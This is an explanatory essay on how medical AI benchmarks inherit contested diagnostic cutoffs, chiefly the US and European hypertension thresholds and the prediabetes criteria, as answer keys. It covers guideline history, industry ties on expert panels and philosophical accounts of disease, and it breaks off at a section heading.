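# Medical AI benchmarks whose correct answers depend on a disputed line between normal and disorder

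## How does a diagnostic cutoff become a benchmark's answer key?

A medical AI benchmark is a collection of patient records, signals, images or questions, each with an answer that its makers treat as correct. Researchers run a model on the collection and count how often its output matches those answers. For many conditions, the correct answer depends on a measurement, such as blood pressure, blood sugar or a child's height. Medical bodies review the evidence and choose a cutoff, and people beyond it count as having the disorder. These bodies do not always choose the same cutoff.

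A person whose blood pressure averages 134/78 over several office visits has hypertension in the United States but not by the European Society of Cardiology's (ESC) definition. The first number (systolic) is the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts, and the second (diastolic) is the pressure between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) defines stage 1 hypertension as 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic. This person's diastolic pressure is below that range, but when the two numbers fall in different categories, the higher category applies (Merck Manuals, *Classification of Blood Pressure in Adults*). ESC (2024) starts hypertension at 140/90 and classifies 134/78 as "elevated" blood pressure.

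Suppose a model analyses the pulse signal from this person's smartwatch and outputs "hypertension". The same output is correct under a US answer key but a false alarm under a European one.

### Two cutoffs and a hundred patients

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) equates it with what AI researchers call ground truth, and notes that "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what qualifies. For hypertension, the reference standard is a properly taken cuff reading plus a rule for interpreting it. That rule contains the label cutoff, the value at which a person counts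 as disordered in the benchmark. The answer key is the full set of resulting labels or, in a written test, the correct options or grading criteria.

The model has its own cutoff, separate from the diagnostic one. Most models output a risk score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert, called the operating point. Papers often call both cutoffs "the threshold", which can confuse readers. The STARD checklist lists them separately, with one item for the cutoff of the test under study and another for the cutoff of the reference standard.

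The table shows 100 invented adults. For simplicity, all have a diastolic pressure below 80, so the label depends only on systolic pressure. The model gets only the watch signal, not the cuff reading.

| Systolic pressure (cuff) | Risk score below 0.3 | Risk score 0.3 to 0.49 | Risk score 0.5 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 130–139 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 140 or more | 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
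| Total | 45 | 20 | 35 | 100 |

The label cutoff is a horizontal line between two rows of this table. The operating point is a vertical line between two columns.

At the European label cutoff of 140, the 25 people in the 140-or-more row are the cases. Prevalence, the share of the population that the label cutoff defines as cases, is therefore 25%. At an operating point of 0.5, the model flags the 35 people who score 0.5 or more. Sensitivity, the share of cases it flags, is 20 of 25, or 80%. Specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is 60 of 75, also 80%. Positive predictive value, which machine learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged people who are cases, here 20 of 35, or 57%.

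If a hospital lowers the operating point to 0.3, the vertical line moves one column to the left and the model flags 55 people. Sensitivity rises to 96%, specificity falls to 59% and positive predictive value falls to 44%. The number of cases stays at 25. The hospital misses fewer patients but gets more false alarms, and it can reverse this by changing the setting back.

With the operating point back at 0.5 and the label cutoff moved to the US value of 130, the horizontal line moves up one row. The model flags the same 35 people as at the start, but prevalence is now 45%, sensitivity 67%, specificity 91% and positive predictive value 86%. One reason Bossuyt and colleagues give for reporting the reference standard in full is that differences in its definition can change estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The 20 people in the 130–139 row, including the person at 134/78, are the reclassified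 group, whose labels change when the label cutoff moves. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru*, which sorts the same national survey readings by a European and a US rule, uses the term "discordance zone" for undiagnosed people in this position.

Researchers who want to compare models without choosing an operating point usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case. Changing the operating point does not affect the AUROC, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores, but changing the label cutoff can, because it changes who counts as a case. In the table, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.84 when the label cutoff is 140 and 0.86 when it is 130.

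### How the cutoff gets in

Most directly, a benchmark's builders apply the cutoff to recorded measurements, such as cuff readings, to label every person in a dataset. Much of this work uses photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a watch or finger clip shines light into the skin and tracks the change in blood volume with each heartbeat. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), written for a European metrology project, defines a PPG task with the ESC's three classes: non-elevated, elevated and hypertensive. *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning* (2026) sets a very similar task using the US rule, under which 130 systolic or 80 diastolic is enough to count as hypertension. In its larger dataset, from 9,427 people going about their daily lives, systolic pressure averages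 127.2 with a standard deviation of 15.7, so the US cutoff falls close to the middle of the group and many people are near it.

Both of these evaluations state their rule, so anyone with the readings can relabel the data. *CardioMeta* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) defines hypertension partly by a "systolic blood pressure threshold" but never gives its value, so a reader cannot tell whether 134 is above or below it. *Generalizable Blood Pressure Estimation from Multi-Wavelength PPG Using Curriculum-Adversarial Learning* (2025) describes a public dataset in which 66 of 180 people have hypertension, defined as at least 130 systolic or at least 90 diastolic. This definition combines the US systolic cutoff with the European diastolic cutoff, so it matches neither guideline.

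A benchmark can also apply a cutoff to measurements taken under different conditions from those the cutoff was defined for. *Using CNN and HHT to Predict Blood Pressure Level Based on Photoplethysmography* takes its categories from an earlier US report and applies them to the highest pressures in five-second stretches of a hospital patient's arterial recording. The report defined those categories for an average of seated readings over several office visits, which is a different quantity even though the unit is the same.

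Laboratory tests enter benchmarks in the same way. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, a benchmark built from the health records of 6,739 Stanford patients, ask a model to predict whether the next hemoglobin result will show anemia. They grade results as normal, mild, moderate or severe, then merge the three abnormal grades for their main experiments. The correct answer then depends on a single cutoff, 120 grams per litre, for both men and women. *Context Clues* (2024) reuses that cutoff, along with EHRSHOT's cutoffs for low sodium and low blood sugar. Cutoffs can pass from one benchmark to the next without anyone re-examining the reasons for them. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026), which sets 50 laboratory prediction tasks for a model that reads heart tracings, is unusually explicit about the limits of its cutoffs. A note to its table says that they define the tasks, are not universal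 clinical ranges, and do not account for age or sex.

Sometimes clinicians have already applied the cutoff before the benchmark is built. EHRSHOT's hypertension task labels patients by diagnosis code, without using blood pressure values. A patient counts as positive if a code for essential hypertension enters the record within a year of discharge, and the code is there because a clinician decided that the patient qualified, by whatever guideline or habit prevailed. EHRSHOT therefore has an explicit cutoff for anemia and an implicit one for hypertension. An implicit cutoff is harder to vary, since relabelling would mean guessing what each clinician would have done under another rule.

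A label based on a diagnostic cutoff can stay in a dataset after the guideline behind it changes. In *A new, short-recorded photoplethysmogram dataset for blood pressure monitoring in China*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe some of their 219 hospital patients as diagnosed with "prehypertension", a category that the current US guideline does not contain. A later study of the same patients, *Photoplethysmography acceleration indices as digital biomarkers of cardiometabolic health*, keeps the category. Liang and colleagues published the blood pressure readings with the diagnoses, so users of this dataset can relabel the patients using a different cutoff.

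In tests of language models, the cutoff is built into the wording of the questions or the grading rubric. An exam question might describe a patient at 134/78 and offer both "stage 1 hypertension" and "elevated blood pressure" as options. The correct answer then depends on which guideline the question writer had in mind. A rubric for free-text answers also relies on a cutoff if it awards a point for telling this patient that they have hypertension. *PulseLM* (2026) combines this method with the rule-based one. It sorts blood pressure readings into categories by a US-style rule and turns the categories into question-and-answer pairs, so the answer is a category instead of the original number.

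*FindTheFlaws* (2025) shows how hard it can be to detect a guideline inside an exam key. Without seeing the key, clinicians judged a GPT-4 model's long answers to 319 questions from MedQA, a set of US-based exam questions. Each clinician agreed with the key on between 50.7% and 58.8% of questions. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that were difficult for the model, so these figures don't represent MedQA as a whole. Where clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a hard question, a faulty key, or a difference between UK training and the US standards behind the questions.

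### What more careful labelling can and cannot repair

A faulty key, a difference in standards, and the other ways a label can go wrong call for different responses. One of these other ways is measurement error, where the recorded number is off. According to the ESC, blood pressures taken in routine practice can run 5 to 10 mmHg above those taken under research conditions, so a person whose usual systolic pressure is 134 could easily be recorded as 141 in a busy clinic. Repeated readings and readings outside the office reduce this error. Harris and colleagues illustrate the general situation with an estimate, an uncertainty bar around it, and a dashed line for the limit that triggers treatment. Better measurement shortens the bar but does not move the dashed line.

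Labelling mistakes are simpler still, because competent people have little to argue about once someone points them out. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports several in a benchmark of medical calculations, including an albumin value that was probably hemoglobin, a coma score that counted one component twice, and a correction for high blood sugar applied to a patient whose blood sugar was low. In all seven reviews it describes, physicians agreed that there was an error. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removes exam items with wrong answer keys, including one on which cranial nerve controls chewing. A physician working on *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that depend on missing photographs.

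Late diagnosis codes are a less visible mistake, and *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) lets us compare correcting them with changing a definition. For anemia, one type of model reached an AUROC of 0.643 when its training labels came from recorded diagnoses and 0.720 when they came from measured hemoglobin. The gain comes from closing the gap between patients' records and their blood test results. The paper also tries a stricter cutoff, hemoglobin below 11, which reduces the number of people in the anemia range from 7,600 to 1,311 by changing the definition rather than correcting an error.

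Experts may also see different things in the same image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two board-certified radiologists check the labels on 120 images from two large public collections. In most cases where they disagreed (19 of 24 in one collection, 21 of 23 in the other), one accepted the labelled disease while the other found nothing or could not make it out. More readers or a better scan would reduce this kind of disagreement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses bone marrow slides to argue that majority votes hide such disagreement and that ground truth is "a contingent social artifact". The argument has force, but the phrase does not distinguish between two situations. Readers may disagree about which cells are on the slide, or they may agree about the cells but disagree about what to call them.

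Blood pressure is an example of the second situation. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is measured correctly over many visits and recorded without error, and ten cardiologists all read the average as 134/78. Five follow the US guideline and write "hypertension", while the other five follow the European guideline and write "elevated". A majority vote is tied. An eleventh cardiologist would break the tie, but the result would depend only on where that cardiologist trained.

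*Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) labels smartwatch users by the 130/80 rule and, to reduce "label uncertainty", drops readings within 8 mmHg of either boundary, such as 134/78, from training. This is a sensible guard against measurement error, since readings near the line are the most likely to land on the wrong side by accident, but it does not resolve the disagreement over where the line belongs. A reading of 139/70 lies outside the buffer, so the model is trained to classify it as hypertension, while a European cardiologist would call it elevated blood pressure rather than hypertension.

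A cutoff is contested when competent bodies with the same data draw it in different places, as they do for systolic pressures between 130 and 140. The 130-or-90 rule doesn't qualify because neither guideline supports it, and "prehypertension" doesn't because it is only out of date. *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* compares the US guideline with two European ones. A systolic pressure of 134 is stage 1 hypertension in the US, elevated for the ESC, and high-normal for the European Society of Hypertension. The ESC itself describes the risk from blood pressure as continuous, with no point at which normal ends, and choosing a cutoff on such a scale also requires a judgment about which harms matter most.

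The US and European guidelines differ less on treatment than their diagnostic labels suggest. For people at high cardiovascular risk, both the US guideline and the ESC recommend drugs from 130/80, in the ESC's case after three months of lifestyle changes. For people at lower risk, the US guideline allows drugs at that level if lifestyle changes fail, while the ESC generally reserves them for readings of 140/90 or above. *Comparison of European vs American High Blood Pressure Guidelines* (Grassi, 2025) presents a wider gap, with a US treatment threshold of 130/80 and a European one of 140/90, but it leaves out the ESC's provision for high-risk patients. Two doctors following different guidelines could therefore give the same high-risk patient the same prescription but record different diagnoses, and these benchmarks score the diagnosis.

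## How and why have diagnostic cutoffs been revised?

Until 2017 the US and European guidelines both set the threshold for hypertension at 140/90, so a reading of 134/78 was below it in both. Under US guidelines, this reading was "high-normal" in 1997, "prehypertension" from 2003 and "stage 1 hypertension" from 2017. Blood sugar cutoffs have a more complicated history, because medical bodies have both revised them and disagreed about which test to use.

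### US blood pressure categories, 2003 to 2025

In May 2003 a committee working for the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) replaced the three 1997 blood pressure categories below 140/90 (optimal, normal and high-normal) with two. Normal now meant below 120/80, and 120–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic became "prehypertension". *NHLBI Issues New High Blood Pressure Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2003) put about 45 million people, 22% of US adults, in the new category.

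The committee's main reason for creating the prehypertension category was that the risk of death from heart disease and stroke starts to rise at about 115/75 and doubles with each further 20/10. It also cited evidence that 90% of people without hypertension at age 55 go on to develop it. The institute's director hoped the new name would prompt people to act early. The committee did not recommend drugs for prehypertension unless the patient had another condition that required them, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Its evidence showed that risk begins well below 140, but because the risk climbs steadily from 115, the evidence gave no particular reason to start the category at 120.

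Doctors disagreed over the next revision. The committee's successors published their own report, which raised the blood pressure level for starting treatment in most older adults from 140/90 to 150/90 but did not change the definition of hypertension. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology then took over writing the national guideline. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension*, primary care groups declined to join the new panel because of concerns about conflicts of interest and methods.

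In November 2017 that panel lowered the cutoff for hypertension to 130/80. It abolished prehypertension, renamed its lower part (120–129 systolic with a diastolic below 80) "elevated", and made the rest stage 1 hypertension. It also moved the start of stage 2 from 160/100 to 140/90, which matters for any benchmark that grades severity. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2017) gives the basis for the revision as "risk and clinical trial experience". A synopsis of the guideline reproduced in *Disorders of Aging* (2018) reports that adults in the new stage 1 range have roughly twice the cardiovascular risk of adults with normal pressure.

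### What SPRINT tested

The trial experience came largely from SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial. It enrolled more than 9,300 people aged 50 or older with hypertension and a high risk of heart disease, at about 100 medical centres (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2017). Researchers assigned each person to a systolic target below 120 or below 140, and the group with the lower target had better cardiovascular outcomes. Healio's *New guideline widens hypertension definition, incorporates CV risk* (2018) reports that this result influenced the new definition of hypertension. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* describes the lower 2017 treatment target as "largely driven" by data from studies such as SPRINT.

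SPRINT compared two intensities of treatment in high-risk people. It did not test whether a 35-year-old at 134/78 with no other risk factors does better with a diagnosis of hypertension than without one. To justify a definition that covers all adults, the panel also needed the observational finding of doubled risk and a judgment that this increase was enough.

The benefit of treatment also depends on the starting risk. The College cites a review in which each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by 20%, strokes by 27% and deaths from any cause by 13%. These are relative reductions. If two people with stage 1 hypertension have a 15% and a 3% chance of a major event over ten years, a 20% reduction lowers their risks to 12% and 2.4%. Treating a hundred people would therefore prevent three events at the higher starting risk and fewer than one at the lower.

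Treatment also carries risks. *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline*, an editorial for family doctors, reports serious adverse events in 38.3% of patients under intensive treatment and 37.1% under standard treatment. The overall difference is small, but low blood pressure, fainting, electrolyte problems and acute kidney injury were all significantly more common with intensive treatment.

Trial results are harder to apply in clinics because the two settings measure blood pressure differently. SPRINT's staff used automated cuffs after patients had rested, often with nobody else in the room. Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025), in the current US *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults*, note that unattended automated readings average lower than readings a clinician takes. However, they also note that the few randomised comparisons typically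 found no difference between attended and unattended automated readings when staff followed the same protocol. Careful measurement may therefore matter more than leaving the patient alone. If routine readings run 5 to 10 mmHg above research readings, as the ESC estimates, a patient recorded at 134 in a clinic would have measured 124 to 129 in a trial, below the US cutoff.

### Who declined to endorse the change

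The American Academy of Family Physicians refused to endorse the 2017 guideline. Its objections, set out in *Guidelines Developed by External Organizations Not Endorsed by the AAFP*, are mostly about how the panel reached its conclusions. The panel made more than 100 recommendations but commissioned a systematic review for only four questions, and that review did not assess the harms of treating to a lower blood pressure. In the Academy's reading of the evidence, lower targets may slightly reduce cardiovascular events but do not reduce overall mortality, cardiovascular mortality, heart attacks or kidney events. It also thought the panel had given too much weight to SPRINT, a trial that was stopped early because of benefit. Stopping early can exaggerate the benefit and leave harms under-reported.

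This reading conflicts less with the College's 13% reduction in deaths than it seems to, because that figure is the effect of lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg, whereas the Academy asked what a lower target adds to a standard one.

The Academy also objected that the chair of SPRINT's steering committee chaired the guideline panel and so was helping to judge the importance of his own trial. The panel had addressed members' relationships with industry but not intellectual conflicts of this kind. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, also did not sponsor the 2017 guideline. It had issued separate guidance with the Academy for adults aged 60 and over, and both bodies recommended that doctors consider lower targets for some patients and make the decision together with them.

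The 2025 revision kept all the 2017 blood pressure categories. It acknowledges that risk rises continuously, with relative event rates increasing from systolic pressures as low as 90 in people without major risk factors. It describes the choice and naming of the categories as a "pragmatic interpretation" of risk and trial benefit. The American College of Cardiology's list of endorsing bodies includes the American Medical Association and the Society of General Internal Medicine, neither of which sponsored the 2017 version. The American Academy of Family Physicians is still not on it.

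The cutoff stayed at 130/80, but the treatment advice changed. Under the 2017 guideline, a low-risk person could stay in the stage 1 range without taking drugs. The 2025 panel recommends drugs if three to six months of lifestyle change don't bring the pressure below 130/80. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, studies since 2017 have strengthened the case for lower targets. The new evidence therefore weakens part of the criticism of the 2017 guideline, though it relates more directly to treatment than to where a disorder begins.

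### Europe changed the target and kept the label

The European Society of Cardiology had the same trials but kept its hypertension cutoff at 140/90 in August 2024. It introduced a category called "elevated blood pressure" for readings of 120–139 systolic or 70–89 diastolic. It also set a new systolic target of 120–129 for most patients taking blood pressure drugs. Earlier European guidelines had generally recommended getting below 140/90 first and considering a lower target only afterwards.

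The two chairs of the ESC's task force said the new category was meant to identify people who could benefit from more intensive treatment before they reach the traditional cutoff. One of them, Bill McEvoy, said in a European Society of Cardiology (2024) statement that people "do not go from normal BP to hypertensive overnight". The ESC also added "elevated blood pressure" to the guideline's title to reflect a continuous scale of risk. In the United States, the same observation about continuous risk had accompanied a lower cutoff for hypertension itself.

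The European scheme is wider in one respect, because its elevated category starts at a diastolic pressure of 70. A person at 116/74 therefore has elevated blood pressure in Europe but normal blood pressure in the United States. With three or more categories, a European answer key can thus place a reading in a higher or lower category than an American one. Europe also has no single position. Lauder and Mahfoud (2024), in *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure*, point out that the European Society of Hypertension, which co-wrote the 2018 guideline, did not contribute to the 2024 guideline and had published its own in 2023.

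### How many people changed label

Healio (2017) reports the guideline authors' estimate that the share of US adults with hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, or from 72.2 million people to 103.3 million. About 31 million people were newly classed as hypertensive without any change in their blood pressure. The American College of Cardiology stressed in *High blood pressure redefined for first time in 14 years* (2017) that the number needing drugs would rise far less. In the survey data behind the estimate, the share of adults recommended medication rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%.

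Other countries saw larger shifts. *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal* (Al Kibria, Swasey and colleagues, 2018) applied both definitions to a national survey of 13,519 adults. *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services* (Mahdavi, Parsaeian and colleagues, 2020) did the same for about 27,000 Iranian adults. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* covers South Korea, where 5.6 million people were relabeled.

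| Country | Hypertension at 140/90 | Hypertension at 130/80 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.9% | 45.6% | 13.7 |
| South Korea | 30.4% | 49.2% | 18.8 |
| Nepal | 21.2% | 44.2% | 23.0 |
| Iran | 29.9% | 53.7% | 23.8 |

The size of the rise in hypertension depends on how many people in a country have readings between the old and new cutoffs. In Nepal, 51.9% of adults had normal blood pressure under both definitions, since both set the upper limit of normal at 120/80. All the newly hypertensive people had previously been classed as prehypertensive, a category that covered 26.9% of adults. The category that replaced it, elevated blood pressure, covered 3.9%. Stage 2 hypertension almost tripled, from 6.6% to 19.0%, because its cutoff fell by 20/10.

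Many Nepalese adults met the 2017 definition of hypertension through its diastolic cutoff. The median systolic pressure among those who met the definition was 126, so at least half were below the systolic cutoff of 130 and qualified through their diastolic pressure or because they were already taking medication. A benchmark that applied only the systolic cutoff to this survey would label a much smaller group as hypertensive.

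Young adults were the most affected in relative terms. Hypertension rose from 6.1% to 24.6% among Nepalese aged 18 to 29, and from 7.3% to 30.7% among Iranians aged 25 to 34. Young adults also have the lowest short-term risk of a heart attack or stroke, so the benefit of diagnosing them is the hardest to show. The US panel's supporters reply that risk accumulates over a lifetime. The College cites evidence that people whose hypertension begins before 45 have more than twice the risk of cardiovascular disease and death.

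The new cutoff also changed every statistic that has the number of cases in its denominator. In Iran, the share of people with hypertension who knew they had it fell from 59.2% to 37.1%, and the share of treated patients whose blood pressure was under control fell from 39.1% to 19.6%. These figures describe the same people on the same day, so they don't show that Iranian health care got worse. The share of Iranian adults eligible for drugs rose from 28.6% to 37.2%, a much larger increase than in the United States. A guideline panel's assurance that a new cutoff will lead to little extra treatment may therefore hold only for the population the panel studied.

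### Blood sugar and its rival tests

Doctors can diagnose diabetes from several blood tests. Fasting glucose is the blood sugar level after at least eight hours without food. Two-hour glucose is the level two hours after a standard sugary drink. HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Each test has its own cutoffs, which have changed at different times.

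In 1997 an expert committee of the American Diabetes Association (ADA) lowered the fasting glucose cutoff for diabetes from 140 to 126 mg/dL. The committee wanted the fasting test to agree better with the two-hour glucose tolerance test. Nearly everyone with a fasting level of 140 also exceeded the two-hour cutoff of 200, but only about a quarter of people whose undiagnosed diabetes met the two-hour cutoff had a fasting level that high. The committee also considered the levels at which diabetic eye damage becomes more common. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin estimated in 1999 that the change would classify about 1.7 million more Americans as having diabetes. The World Health Organization (WHO) also adopted the new fasting cutoff.

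The two tests still picked out different people. The DECODE study group, which pooled European surveys in 1998, found 1,517 people without a previous diagnosis of diabetes who met the new fasting cutoff, the two-hour cutoff or both. Of these, 28% met both, 40% met only the fasting cutoff and 31% met only the two-hour cutoff. Lowering the fasting cutoff could bring the numbers of people diagnosed by each test closer together without making the tests diagnose the same people.

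The 1997 committee had also created a category just below diabetes, "impaired fasting glucose", for fasting levels of 110 to 125. In 2003 the ADA lowered the start of this range to 100. Its committee argued that a level near 100 better predicted who would later develop diabetes in several populations, and that the change would make the category closer in size to its two-hour equivalent. The WHO reviewed the question in 2006 and stayed at 110. Its experts were concerned that the lower cutoff would label many more people, and about the effect on those people and on health systems. They noted that the people it added had a lower risk of diabetes than those already above 110, and they found no evidence that labelling them improved their health. The two bodies largely agreed on how risk rises with fasting glucose, but differed over how much risk, and how much proof of benefit, a label requires.

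Guidelines also disagree about the HbA1c cutoff for prediabetes. In 2009 an International Expert Committee proposed diagnosing diabetes at 6.5% and described people from 6.0% to just under 6.5% as at highest risk. The ADA accepted 6.5% for diabetes the following year but started prediabetes at 5.7%. Canadian and British guidance starts it at 6.0%. Someone with an HbA1c of 5.8% therefore meets the American cutoff for prediabetes but not the Canadian or British one.

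Warren, Pankow and colleagues compared these definitions in *Comparative prognostic performance of definitions of prediabetes* (2017), using measurements taken in the early 1990s from 10,844 middle-aged Americans without diabetes.

| Definition of prediabetes | Range | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose, ADA | 100–125 mg/dL | 38% |
| Fasting glucose, WHO | 110–125 mg/dL | 11% |
| HbA1c, ADA | 5.7–6.4% | 19% |
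| HbA1c, International Expert Committee | 6.0–6.4% | 9% |

Lowering the fasting glucose cutoff from 110 to 100 mg/dL more than triples the number of people classified as having prediabetes. The ADA's fasting range also includes twice as many people as its HbA1c range. The ADA's fasting definition identified more of the people who later developed diabetes, while the HbA1c definitions labelled fewer of those who did not. More careful laboratory work would not remove these differences between tests, because fasting glucose and glucose after a sugar drink depend on partly different processes in the liver, muscles and pancreas, and HbA1c also depends on how long red blood cells survive.

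In 2024 the International Diabetes Federation proposed another test, which measures glucose one hour after the sugary drink. Its cutoffs are 155 mg/dL for "intermediate hyperglycaemia", the Federation's term for prediabetes, and 209 mg/dL for diabetes. The Federation argued that the one-hour test detects risk earlier than the existing tests and saves patients an hour of waiting. Because some people exceed 155 at one hour but are normal on every other test, the proposal adds another group whose label depends on which measurement a benchmark's builders had.

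### Which way definitions move, and who moves them

In both histories, the revisions mostly increased diagnosis. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined whether this is a general pattern. They took common conditions from lists of the costliest adult diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States, and looked for the most recent expert panel to change each definition between 2000 and April 2013. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions. All six authors then judged whether each set of changes would label more or fewer people as having the condition.

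Ten publications widened the definition, one narrowed it, and in five the effect was unclear. Some panels widened the definition by creating a "pre-disease", as the 2003 hypertension committee did, and others by lowering a threshold or adopting earlier or more sensitive tests. Six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, usually in a sentence or two, and none assessed them rigorously. The 2003 hypertension report did not mention possible harms.

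On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies. The typical member with ties had them to seven companies, and people with ties chaired 12 of the panels. On the hypertension committee, nine of 11 members had ties. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight members.

Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish that industry money widens definitions, because it had no comparison group of panels without ties. The only panel to narrow a definition dealt with anemia in chronic kidney disease and brought its definition into line with the WHO's. Fifteen of its 17 members had industry ties, 13 of them to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition. The International Expert Committee of 2009 reported no relevant conflicts. It was also one of the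 few panels to weigh a harm explicitly, comparing the stigma and cost of a mistaken diabetes diagnosis with the small clinical consequences of a delayed one. Its new test added some people to the diagnosis and dropped others, and Moynihan and colleagues could not tell whether the change widened or narrowed the definition of diabetes.

The sample also covers only US panels, and disclosed ties probably understate the real number. Conditions with large drug markets may attract more industry money and more pressure to diagnose early. If the latest panel had left a definition unchanged, the researchers kept searching until they found one that had changed it. Their count can therefore indicate the direction of revisions, but not how often panels leave a definition unchanged.

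Whether widening a diagnosis is a problem depends on what happens to the people it adds. The main criticism is that it causes overdiagnosis, which *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) defines in two ways. In the narrow sense, a test finds an abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the person's life. In the broad sense, a person with mild symptoms or very low risk receives a label that, with subsequent treatment, may do more harm than good. The narrow sense suits a slow-growing tumour, but the broad sense is more useful for blood pressure and blood sugar, because nobody can predict which person with a blood pressure of 134/78 will have a stroke.

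Critics who call a wider definition overdiagnosis in this broad sense still have to show that its harms outweigh its benefits. Schwartz and Woloshin calculated in 1999 that new definitions of high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and overweight would together label 75% of US adults as diseased, but they left open how many would benefit. Moynihan and colleagues found that question still largely unanswered in 2013. Labelling a high proportion of adults is not in itself evidence of error, because most adults in a population can be at avoidable risk.

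The case for widening is strong where early action works. According to the 2014 essay, lower thresholds can improve health in many cases. Earlier diagnosis of hypertension, for example, can prompt people to change their habits or start medication. More sensitive blood tests have allowed doctors to recognise heart attacks they used to miss. Raising a cutoff can also do harm, by leaving people untreated who would have benefited. But Moynihan and colleagues found that panels argued for the benefits of widening without measuring the harms, so readers of a guideline could not check whether the benefits outweighed them.

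### Labels with a date and a place

A benchmark label such as "hypertension" or "prediabetes" is incomplete unless it specifies the guideline, year and test used. US hospital records from before and after November 2017 may contain two definitions of hypertension under one diagnosis code, and because doctors adopt new guidelines at different speeds, no single date cleanly separates the two.

Most revisions widen the definition of a disorder, so old answer keys mostly err by labeling people as normal who would now be diagnosed. If a model has learned the current US definition of hypertension and is scored against an answer key from 2015, its diagnoses of people with a systolic blood pressure of 130–139 mm Hg will tend to be counted as false positives, even though a cardiologist using today's US guideline would also diagnose them. A model trained on older records and scored against a new key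 will instead appear to miss cases.

Current guidelines differ between organizations and countries, so updating the answer key to the latest guideline doesn't remove every disagreement. A person with a fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 5.8% has prediabetes on both measures under the ADA's criteria, but is below the WHO's fasting glucose limit and the 6.0% HbA1c limit used in Canada. A benchmark's builders have to choose between these criteria or score the model against both.

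## Can facts alone settle where a disorder begins?

Benchmark builders would not have to choose between the ADA's and the WHO's criteria if biological facts settled where prediabetes begins. Philosophers of medicine have tried to define disease using only facts about how bodies work, and their definitions explain fairly well why heart failure is a disorder and blue eyes are not. They have had much less success saying where a disorder starts on a continuous scale.

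### Disease as unusually poor function

The best-known of these definitions comes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, starts from the functions of the body's parts, meaning what they typically contribute to survival and reproduction. He defines a disease as an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the level typical of a person's reference class, usually people of the same sex and age group. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, still defines the pathological as statistically subnormal function relative to species, sex and age.

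This definition does not depend on whether anyone minds the condition. It can explain why people who cannot make insulin have a disease while people who cannot make vitamin C do not. Human bodies typically make insulin, but none make vitamin C. Boorse counts diabetes as a disease even if the patient has not noticed it, because insulin secretion is unusually low.

On Boorse's account, a short person has a disease only if some function is far below the average for the reference class. But functions, like height, vary continuously. Some hearts pump more efficiently than others, for example, so Boorse has to say how far below average a function must be to count as diseased. He answers that the distance "can only be conventionally chosen". He does not think this matters much, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

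Facts alone seem to settle whether someone has type 1 diabetes or a severed spinal cord. They settle less clearly where high blood pressure begins, because so many people are close to the line that the 2017 revision of the US guideline relabelled millions of adults as having it.

Someone also has to choose the reference class, the group a person is compared with. Focusing on this choice, Kingma (2007) argues in *What is it to be healthy?* that Boorse cannot defend his claim that health depends on empirical facts alone. Physiologists can measure how well a group functions, but their measurements do not determine which group is the right comparison for a given person. EHRSHOT uses the same anemia cutoff for men and women, while Boorse would use separate ones. Similarly, a short child of short parents could be abnormal compared with all children of the same age and sex, but typical compared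 with only those whose parents are similarly short.

### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

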